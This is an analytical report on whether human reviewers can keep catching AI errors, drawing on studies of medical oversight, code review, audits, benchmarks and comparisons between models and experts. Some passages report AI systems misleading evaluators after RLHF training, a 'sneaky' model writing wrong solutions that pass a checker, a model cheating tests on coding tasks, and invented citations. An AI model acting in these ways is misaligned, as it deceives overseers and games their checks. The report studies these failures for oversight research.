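An AI's error rate can also rise, for example when people start giving it harder work, and reviewers may be slow to notice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026). Forty-eight participants, whom the paper calls physicians although 18 were final-year medical students, classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for each. The researchers said that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its actual accuracy from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

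Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants rejected 58% of those recommendations. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants said unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly whether it had changed.

Half the participants had to give their own classification before seeing the AI's, which the researchers expected to help. In the last block, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The first group's initial answers had not become less accurate over the trial, so some of them must have given up a correct answer for a wrong recommendation. Their confidence in their own judgment also fell sooner than their trust in the AI did.

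The trial suggests that reviewers who expect few errors may keep expecting few after errors become frequent. A forecast that assumes people will adjust their scrutiny to the real error rate is therefore probably too optimistic. The trial doesn't measure the effect of rarity, because errors became more common as it went on. It also can't separate the effect of the wrong advice in the last block from the effect of the mismatched sound and picture, which the researchers deliberately introduced in the same block.

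### Training on approval

When developers train a model on human approval, they correct the errors that raters notice. Suppose a batch of work contains ten obvious errors, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and ten subtle ones, which they catch 20% of the time. Recall is 55%. If training removes nine of the obvious errors and one of the subtle ones, recall falls to 27%, even though each remaining error is as easy to catch as before. The average number of missed errors also falls, from 9 to 7.3.

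Training might also make the remaining errors more convincing, which could increase the number that reviewers miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, with models that are now several generations old. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages, using two different stand-ins for human approval, and another to write short programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each question. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests, so their review was not strictly unaided.

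Training barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators accepted more of the wrong outputs. On the passages, the share of wrong answers that they accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one stand-in and from 47% to 70% with the other. On the programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. The evaluators still used all of their time on the passages and spent slightly longer on the programs, so less effort doesn't explain the change. After training, the wrong answers came with more persuasive invented evidence, and the wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluators wrote.

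Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged the result in a post for ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code had cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to about 87% of questions. The reward model, the program that scored answers during training, did not receive the passage at all. The model could therefore raise its score only by sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the score rise while accuracy fell.

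The replicators reran only one of Wen and colleagues' three training set-ups and didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how well people would have caught the corrected model's remaining errors. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. But the effect sizes that Wen and colleagues reported are a poor guide to how ordinary training affects recall.

The effect seems to depend on whether the scorer can tell a right answer from a convincing one, which would explain both pieces of work. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and those models misled people far less often when they were wrong. A scorer that hasn't seen the passage cannot tell right answers from convincing ones, and an expert who cannot follow a long piece of AI research may be in much the same position. If so, the effect would be weak while raters understand the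 work and grow as they stop understanding it, which is the period being forecast.

### Errors unlike human ones

Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that AI mistakes will be harder to find partly because they differ from the ones people make. Their paper is about using AI agents to research whether future AI systems are safe. They are most concerned about tasks that have no clear test of success and on which people make systematic errors of judgment, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a larger one.

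Reviewers learn from human work which errors to look for. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an AI agent might name a test for deceptive behaviour "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. Once someone has pointed out the mistake, anyone can look for it. Unfamiliar errors like this should lower recall for a while after a new model appears and then matter less, provided that somebody discovers them.

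Bowkis and colleagues also say that people might be unable to evaluate some arguments at all. A safety case for a very capable system might rest on concepts that humans don't have, or on patterns that a model has learned from more data than anyone could read. Experience would not help a reviewer much with such arguments. Scientists have often accepted bad ideas for decades before correcting them, as physicists did with the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that safety research can rely on the same process, because people might deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

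This is an argument rather than an experiment, and it includes the concession that many such errors are "currently relatively easy to catch". Its examples are crude failures. On impossible coding tasks, for instance, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. There is little evidence that today's errors are alien to people. The online raters described earlier did worse on the questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong, as one would expect if people and models found many of the same things hard. Measuring whether experts catch a smaller share of errors typical of AI than of equally serious errors typical of people would help more than further argument.

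### Whether reviewers learn

Reviewers may, however, get to know a model's habits. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers complete six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, one of the agent's programs contained a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. The programmers found and fixed 10 of 36 of these defects in the first round. After seeing how their solutions had done, they fixed 18 of 35 in the second.

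A rise from 28% to 51% is large for such a small intervention. But no comparison group went through both rounds without seeing results, so some of the gain may have come from practice with the software. The programmers could also run tests. Because the second round used different tasks, they had probably learned to look harder rather than learned where this agent goes wrong.

The improvement may not last. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task just before had visibly failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came between the failure and the defect. The second figure could easily be far off because those 11 tasks came from just six people, but it suggests that alertness can fade after a single success. Reviewers will see longer runs of success as models improve. Frequent users of AI agents fixed no more defects than people who rarely used them, whereas advanced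 Python programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%. Anything reviewers do learn about one model's tendencies may also have to be relearned when the next model replaces it.

### Work that is easier to check

Developers could instead train models to produce work that people can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, found that training a model only for correct answers made solutions to school mathematics problems harder to follow. When they trained a model to write solutions that a smaller model could verify, people working under a time limit judged those solutions more accurately. They also trained a "sneaky" version to write wrong solutions that the smaller model would accept, and people became worse at judging those.

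A training method can raise the share of errors that human reviewers catch, at least on problems whose answers the researchers already know. It is much less certain to work for research at the edge of what experts understand, where nobody can reliably identify the wrong solutions for training.

### Fewer errors against lower recall

Accepted work can improve while recall falls, as in the earlier example of 100 outputs. In the model Lijo (2026) gives in *Counting the Bandages*, a sensible reviewer would aim for this. The longer someone checks a draft, the more likely they are to find an error, but each extra minute adds less than the one before. The reviewer stops when another minute of checking is likely to save less than a minute. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, and wastes 600 minutes if it gets through. The recall figures below follow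 from Lijo's formulas.

| Drafts with an error | Minutes spent checking | Recall | Drafts with a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 | 96% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 | 83% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 0.5% |

The share of errors the reviewer catches falls sharply, but the work that passes review is never worse. The reviewer spends less time checking because the AI is better, and would check for longer again if a missed error had worse consequences.

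The table assumes that each error stays as easy to find as before, but selection and unfamiliarity both give reason to doubt this. If errors took 20 minutes to find instead of five, checking would be worthwhile only when more than 3.4% of drafts contained one. A reviewer whose AI had improved from making errors in 20% of drafts to 2% would then stop checking, and the share of drafts with a missed error would rise from 0.85% to 2%. The total for checking, repairs and damage would still fall from 23 minutes per draft to about 12. That trade-off is fine for a business report but less reassuring for a claim that an AI system is safe. If work were made easier to check, so that errors took half as long to find, about half as many would get through, as long as checking was still worthwhile.

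Lijo has tested the model only on AI reviewers. When one reviewer was told that a drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. The saving in the table depends on reviewers knowing the error rate, but most participants in the heart-sound trial didn't notice when that rate changed.

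The total number of errors can also rise as models improve, if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. *Flow-by-Flow* makes this point in reply to people who expect accuracy to solve the problem, and argues that the total matters where a single failure can do severe harm. For example, if a model makes half as many errors per program but people ask it for three times as many programs, reviewers with the same recall will miss 50% more errors.

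## What review in working practice shows

In everyday work, unlike in experiments with planted errors, an error that nobody finds leaves no record. Suppose reviewers check V outputs, a share p of which contain an error, and catch a share r of those errors (their recall). As *Flow-by-Flow* sets out, the organisation then sees V × p × r errors and misses V × p × (1 − r). The number of logged errors would halve if recall halved or if the AI made half as many errors, so a manager who has only the log can't tell whether the AI has improved or review has got worse.

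Organisations therefore have to rely on indirect signs, such as how often people later undo a change that reviewers approved.

### Software changes that nobody undid

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of this kind, covering 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues normally review before it is merged into the main version. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

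The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

Yet reverts, the changes that undo earlier ones, did not become more common as a share of all changes. Review could still have become worse, because the revert rate depends on both how many errors reviewers let through and how many of those someone later notices and undoes. The invented figures below, per 100 changes, show three very different situations with the same revert rate.

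| | Review still works | Review has weakened | Review has weakened but the code is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes with an error | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Recall | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Errors merged | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Errors later noticed and reverted | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Errors still unnoticed | 2 | 6 | 2 |

In the middle column, people notice only a quarter of the merged errors instead of half. That could easily happen at a company like this one, because the developers who would notice a bad change are busy with twice as many of their own. They may also repair a faulty change instead of undoing it, especially when AI makes repairs easy. He and colleagues estimate that, by April 2026, AI use had raised bug fixes per developer 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests overall. They could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old defects or new ones. But in the two weeks after merging an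 AI-written change, the developer was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature, which is weak evidence against a large increase in new defects.

Growth can also make the revert rate look too low, because the number of changes rose by nearly 10% a month and reverts come after the changes they undo. If reverts typically came two months later, this month's reverts would undo changes from a month that had about a sixth fewer of them. Dividing those reverts by this month's changes would understate the revert rate by about a sixth.

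He and colleagues treat the flat revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, because reverts should have jumped if reviewers had started missing most of the errors that break a product within days. The rate reveals little about security flaws or mistakes that take years to cause trouble. It also doesn't measure unaided review, because AI tools were reviewing most of the changes by the end.

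Records of unaided review are becoming scarce elsewhere too. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a developer survey in which only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI in code review, and 79% used AI to understand changes or guide their review. Bodkin and colleagues found that human reviewers of leading open-source AI projects wrote fewer comments per line of code as output grew. This drop is ambiguous in the same way as a flat revert rate, because good code needs fewer comments.

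### What maintainers reject

Another approach is to ask qualified people to review work a second time. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a software project accepts. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three open-source projects, and METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written the changes. Most of the changes had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems.

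The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style, but others broke other parts of the program or failed to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, and METR's result shows how risky that assumption is. Estimates of what models can do also depend on whether success is judged by tests or by maintainers. According to The Decoder, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when success meant passing tests, but only about 8 minutes when it meant maintainers' approval.

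METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had actually accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. If all of these changes were sound, the maintainers' false-alarm rate was 32%. It was probably lower, because projects sometimes accept flawed work and the maintainers didn't have the usual automatic checks. The estimate that half of the passing changes were unacceptable already accounts for the maintainers' strictness, because METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%.

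The study has no independent list of errors, so it can't measure recall for the changes that passed the tests. But the maintainers also reviewed 31 AI-written changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, which allows a rough estimate. They accepted a failing change on only one problem. If the tests were right each time, the maintainers caught the flaw on 26 of 27 problems. That is far better than the journal reviewers and software inspectors described earlier, but the changes were small (the human-written versions averaged about 17 lines), and code that fails its tests may be wrong in obvious ways. The maintainers were also strict, which raises both recall and false alarms.

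### Errors found later

Some errors eventually come to light. PHP, a programming language that runs roughly seven in ten websites, is one example. On 21 October 2026, its developers released fixes for two critical flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The flaws affected every version since 2012.

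Experts had looked for this kind of problem two years earlier. In 2024, the security company Quarkslab spent about two months on an audit that included manual code review, though the budget limited its scope, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). The auditors reported 27 vulnerabilities but still rated the code positively, according to heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities*.

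In Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*, Mihail Kirov, one of the five auditors, describes what happened. The auditors read the code line by line and found two problems in the part of PHP that contained the flaws found later. They could make the software crash, suspected there was more to it, and reported a way to knock a server offline. Kirov later worked out that, to find more, they would have needed to change three characters of their test input, add 923 characters of filler and run it on another common type of server, which was outside the audit's scope.

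The auditors found the right place and a real fault, but not what made it dangerous, so whether they caught the error depends on how one scores it. Their report did help a PHP developer, who saw the first signs of the deeper problem while fixing one of the reported ones. But nobody could build a working attack, and every proposed repair broke something else. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that work on a fix stalled repeatedly. In August 2026 a researcher at the security company Calif reported the flaws, and OpenAI, Wiz and Trail of Bits also found them during audits of PHP. Counting the errors found in 2026 would attribute the whole delay to the earlier reviewers, although part of it came after detection.

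Language models sometimes invent references, a much simpler kind of error that anyone can expose by looking up the reference. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), Georgia's Court of Appeals threw out an order in a divorce case because the trial judge had relied on two court decisions that did not exist. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at two leading computer science conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, contained at least two probably invented references.

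Catching these errors would have required no special expertise, so they got through because people did not check. The conference figure isn't a miss rate, because estimating one would require knowing how many submissions contained invented references before review, including those that reviewers rejected. Conference reviewers are also asked to judge the research, and many probably don't consider checking the bibliography their job. A forecast based on such cases would mostly predict whether people check.

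### Wrong answers in expert-written tests

Audits have also found many errors in the tests that researchers use to measure AI, which matters because the tests' answer keys often serve as ground truth. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted 29% of the official answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The exam's creators had experts re-examine a similar subset and put the figure at about 18%. Specialists had written and reviewed the questions, but reviewers did not have to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes.

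The creators' selection process made wrong official answers more common. They logged more than 70,000 attempts to write a question that leading models would get wrong, and sent about 13,000 successful ones to reviewers. A question with a wrong official answer nearly always passes this filter, because a model that answers correctly appears to have failed. If only 3% of the original answers had been wrong, that would be 2,100 questions, or 16% of those the reviewers received. The same would happen in any workplace that sent people only the cases where an AI and an expert disagreed. As the AI improved, the expert's mistakes would account for a growing share of the disagreements.

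SWE-bench Verified has similar flaws, even though programmers had screened the candidates for its 500 problems and discarded about two thirds of them. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. OpenAI later examined the 138 that its models most often failed and found faulty tests in at least 59% of them. One test required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned, so valid solutions failed.

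OpenAI found flaws in 59% of the 138 problems it examined. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500. The screeners missed at least that many, even though they were willing to reject most of the problems they saw. The 59% rate shouldn't be applied to the whole set, because OpenAI looked where flaws were most likely.

### Estimating past recall

Later discoveries give a simple estimate of how well an earlier review worked:

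estimated recall = errors caught at the time ÷ (errors caught at the time + errors found later)

If reviewers caught 30 errors in a program and users found another 20 over the following years, estimated recall is 60%. The estimate is too high whenever some errors remain undiscovered, and it is most inflated for recent work, which people have had the least time to examine. Suppose true recall is always 50% and people find a fifth of the remaining errors each year. A review's estimated recall would be 83% after one year, 60% after five and 53% after ten. A plot of these estimates by review date would show recall rising even though it had stayed at 50%.

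Better ways of finding errors distort estimates of human recall in a different way. If an AI audit finds flaws from the past 15 years, estimated recall falls for every review in that period, and a chart from before the audit can't be compared with one from after it. OpenAI notes that flaws in tests are easier to detect now than they would have been a short time ago. The newer estimates are closer to the truth, but part of the apparent decline in human review would come from the better search.

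PHP shows how hard it is to count even one case. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 19 November 2026) reported seven more critical flaws, one of which was an incomplete fix for October's. Leaving that one out, people had found eight critical flaws since the audit. The audit caught 27 problems in 2024, so estimated recall would be 77% (27 of 35). That figure is close to meaningless because the 27 included problems of every severity while the later eight were all critical, some of the eight may have been outside the auditors' scope or in newer code, and people are still finding more.

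An organisation can do better by keeping records for this purpose. Bodkin and colleagues describe Chan and colleagues' proposal for "oversight effectiveness retrospectives", in which AI companies would trace each defect back to the human and automated review it had passed. Recording each defect's severity and time to discovery would let them compare reviews over equal periods, for example by counting only serious defects found within a year of each review. This would remove much of the false trend, but the results would arrive at least a year late.

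Comparisons between reviewers can be informative even when recall is unknown. Patent examiners get less time per application when they are promoted. According to research that *Flow-by-Flow* cites, they then search less, grant more patents, and grant patents that are less likely to be valid. People never discover every invalid patent, but that affects patents granted before and after a promotion in much the same way, so the comparison is still good evidence from real work that cutting review time lowers quality.

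### Proofs that nobody needs to read

In mathematics, machine checking has removed part of the problem. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

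Nobody could have reviewed that proof by reading it. At ten seconds a line, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, it would take about 24 years. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that computer checks confirmed it too. Someone could read this version at the same speed in about five weeks, perhaps to understand the argument, but confirming the proof doesn't depend on a reader spotting mistakes.

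A person still has to check that the formal statement means what it should. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgot this could state and prove a theorem that is false in ordinary arithmetic, and Lean would rightly accept the proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, this check is short. The statement is that every zero of a certain function, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part ½. Lean's main library already contained a formal version, so mathematicians could examine it before anyone had a proof to defend. They also have to confirm that the proof adds no assumptions of its own, and software can list the assumptions it uses.

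OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory needed more human judgment. The proof, released in October 2026, establishes that the pure quantum version of the theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A computer had checked this proof as well, but a committee of five outside experts still reviewed it before accepting it in November. The official description of the prize problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, requires the theory to satisfy axioms at least as strong as certain established ones. Deciding whether a formal definition meets that standard takes knowledge of both physics and mathematics. It also takes expertise to see what the proof leaves out, which here is the "mass gap", the other half of the problem.

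*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) gives the committee's view that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. A reviewer who knows the literature can catch such an omission, but a proof checker cannot, because the omission does not affect whether the steps are valid.

In mathematics, a forecast of when experts will stop catching wrong steps matters less than it once did, at least where someone supplies a formal proof that a machine can check. People must still review statements, definitions and credit unaided, and the success of the machine check doesn't show what share of the errors they catch there. Most other fields have nothing as reliable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks ways of verifying AI research, with formal proof checkers at the top,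 software tests and physical experiments below them, and human judgment near the bottom. Of the 24 research systems it examined, 83% came with released code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. Without those, a reviewer may not be able to check the result, however much time is available.

### Counting errors that nobody found

When no machine can check whether work is correct, comparing the errors that two people find separately gives an estimate of how many they both missed. The method takes its name, capture–recapture, from ecology. To estimate a fish population, ecologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

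Suppose reviewer A finds 12 errors in a document, reviewer B finds 10, and 6 of the errors are on both lists. B found 6 of A's 12, which suggests that B catches about half of all errors. If B's 10 errors are half of the total, the total is 20:

estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, leaving about 4 of the estimated 20 that neither found. A's estimated recall is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and B's is 50%. With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. If the reviewers had shared 5 errors instead of 6, the estimated total would be 24, and if they had shared 7, it would be about 17. Someone also has to decide whether two differently worded comments describe the same error.

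The method assumes that B is no more likely to find an error that A found than one that A missed. This is false when some errors are easier to spot than others. Suppose the document also contains 10 errors that neither of them could recognise. Their lists and the estimate of 20 stay the same, but the true total is 30. Together they have missed 14 errors instead of 4, and A's true recall is 40% instead of 60%.

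Errors don't have to be invisible for this to happen. If a document has 10 easy errors that each reviewer catches 90% of the time and 30 hard ones that each catches 10% of the time, each reviewer will find about 12 errors and they will share about 8.4. The estimated total is then 17, when the true total is 40. In general,

estimated total ≈ true total × (a × b) ÷ (a × b + c)

where a and b are the two reviewers' recall and c is the covariance, which measures how far they tend to catch the same errors. When c is zero, the estimate is right on average, apart from a small correction for short lists. When c is positive, it is too low. It can also be too high, if the reviewers have different specialities and seldom look for the same things.

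Software engineers have used capture-recapture on inspections since the early 1990s. Lionel Briand and colleagues (2000) evaluated several versions in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*. They found that none was accurate with too few inspectors and that their estimates could be substantially too low. They recommended a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. No version, however, can count errors that every reviewer is certain to miss.

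In the PHP audits, several teams independently found the same two flaws. A naive calculation from any two teams' findings (2 × 2 ÷ 2) would put the total at two, but a month later PHP's developers patched seven more. This isn't a fair test of the method, because the teams may have found other flaws that the news reports left out. Still, auditors who use similar AI tools could well look in the same places and overlook the same flaws.

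Pairing an unaided expert with an AI reviewer should work better than pairing two AI reviewers, provided that neither sees the other's list. The mistakes of the online raters described earlier overlapped with Claude Sonnet's less than Gemini's mistakes did. Because there was still some overlap, the method would probably undercount the errors that both reviewers missed and make the expert look better than they are. If an organisation repeated this on a random sample of its work every few months, and someone confirmed that the reported errors were real, it would have a rough upper limit on the share of errors its experts catch, without waiting years for the missed ones to surface.

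## Studies that compare models with experts

Establishing ground truth takes a lot of work, so researchers more often compare how well models and experts do the same job than measure how many errors experts catch. The models' release dates show roughly when they caught up with experts. If experts stopped being able to check a kind of work at about the time models matched them at producing it, a forecaster could use the date models caught up to predict when review would stop working. Models have already passed some experts at some kinds of work. The effect on review depends mostly on how the reviewer checks.

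### Office work judged blind

The broadest comparison is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations who had an average of 14 years' experience. Each task required a finished piece of work, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared a model's version with a human expert's, without knowing which was which.

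In the first results, which covered 220 tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons and GPT-5 in 38.8%. OpenAI has since reported higher scores, with 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Ties count in the model's favour, so a model that scores 50% is still slightly behind the experts.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how long review takes. An expert needed about 404 minutes on average to do a task and about 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. If the expert reviews the model's work first and redoes the task whenever the work isn't good enough, then

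expected time = review time + share of attempts that fail × time to do the task

With GPT-5's score, this comes to 109 + 0.612 × 404, or about 356 minutes, a saving of 12%. With a score of 83%, it is about 178 minutes, less than half the time the expert would need alone. But the calculation assumes that the expert recognises every inadequate attempt. If the expert recognised only 60% of them, about 7 in every 100 attempts would be inadequate but accepted at the 83% score, and the time saved would appear even larger.

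An output can also lose a GDPval comparison without being wrong. When experts re-examined GPT-5's losing outputs, they judged about 3% of them catastrophic and most of them usable. A winning output may also contain a serious mistake that the grader missed. GDPval is therefore good evidence of which work professionals prefer, but much weaker evidence of how many errors they catch.

### Diagnosing difficult cases

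Medical diagnosis usually has a right answer, which makes it easier to compare models with experts. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses and debate them. The system and human physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases it was right 80% of the time, against 47%.

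Physicians without reference materials got 22% of the 304 hard cases right, according to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. The same news article cites TechCrunch's objection that the physicians were generalists and internists, whereas hospitals would give such cases to specialists or teams. The gap between MAI-DxO and the best available human reviewers is therefore probably smaller than the figures suggest. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish how patients would fare.

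Nobody reviewed MAI-DxO's diagnoses in these results. A physician who would never have thought of a rare disease may still notice, once the system names it, that it doesn't explain one of the symptoms. The planned hospital study could measure how often this happens by recording physicians' opinions of each diagnosis before the confirming tests come back.

### Designing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with human experts on eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model chose experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent wrote and ran the programs, so a model could not do better just by being better at coding. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on an H100, a chip widely used for AI. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, and used the best expert attempt on each problem as the standard.

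Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), reaching the same score with less than half the experimental computing. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. By this measure, frontier models have doubled their efficiency about every three months since December 2025. At that pace, a model would have matched the best experts about three and a half months before Opus 5.5, or between about two weeks and six months before it given the confidence interval. Jaffe and Sherburn also measured progress by final score instead of efficiency. On that scale, progress did not speed up, and performance doubled only about every 15 months. The date when models match experts can therefore depend heavily on the scale used, even when the experiments are the same.

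Every TasteVal problem ends in a score, so an expert doesn't need to follow Opus 5.5's reasoning to tell that it did well. The score does not help a reviewer judge whether a conclusion the model drew along the way was sound. TasteVal also supplies the research problem, so it does not test the ability to choose a worthwhile one, which its creators consider part of research taste.

### Tasks that depend on judgement

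Models do less well when success is a matter of judgement. In November 2026, METR added tasks of this kind to its tests of AI research ability (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and the METR staff who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both results come from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

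The same article says that METR rates Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below" it. The bar is presumably lower than what METR would find useful. The change in rating is some evidence that staff can still tell better designs from worse ones, which rejecting every design would not show by itself.

The philosophy result is harder to interpret. METR (2026) had also used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments to test Opus 5.5 before its release. The quality of a philosophical argument has no answer key, so a model presumably does well on such a test by agreeing with the people who rated the arguments. A model that saw a flaw the raters had missed would lose marks. The models' lower scores probably reflect worse judgement for now, but this kind of test could not show when their judgement had become better than the raters'.

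Even so, the results on the judgement tasks make it unlikely that models have passed experts at research as a whole. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on the tasks in METR's original set, which were easier to do and to check. But models are weakest on work that people also find hard to assess, so the flawed outputs may be concentrated where reviewers are least able to spot the flaws.

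### The case that checking is easier

If checking work is much easier than producing it, people could keep checking models' work long after models surpass them at producing it. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued this in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). His examples included sports fans, who can tell who is winning a game they could not play, and academics, who spend far less effort reviewing a paper than its authors spent on the research.

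Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 is an answer. Computer scientists use the name NP for the large class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and most believe that some of these problems have no quick method of solution. Similarly, seeing that a line in a proof follows from the one before is often much easier than thinking of it. A programmer may need days to write a program, but one test input that produces the wrong output shows that it is faulty.

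In each of these examples, somebody has already found the thing to be checked, which is often not the case in review. If the claim were instead that 8,053 has no factors except 1 and itself, someone checking by hand would have to try dividing it by the 24 prime numbers up to 89, the same work that whoever made the claim had to do. Likewise, a program can pass a hundred tests and still be wrong, even though one failing test would be enough to prove it wrong.

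People can usually confirm a mistake quickly once someone has pointed it out, but a reviewer looking for errors has the harder task of searching through everything that might be wrong. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), the researcher John Wentworth disputed the general argument that checking work is easier than producing it. He pointed out that it's easy to write a program that you know will eventually stop running, but no method can tell for every program someone else might give you whether it will stop.

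As in Leike's example of academic review, reviewing a paper takes much less effort than writing one, but that doesn't make the review good enough. The medical reviewers described earlier missed most of the major errors.

### When checking means redoing the work

For some work, the only thorough check is to do it again. Suppose a literature review cites 80 studies chosen from 2,000 search results. At ten minutes each, a reviewer could confirm in about 13 hours that the review describes those 80 correctly. To find the relevant studies that the writer left out, the reviewer would have to go through the other 1,920. Checking a sample would tell the reviewer something about the writer's general reliability but would miss most of the omissions. If the writer wrongly left out ten studies, a random tenth of the search results would contain one of them on average, and none about a third of the time.

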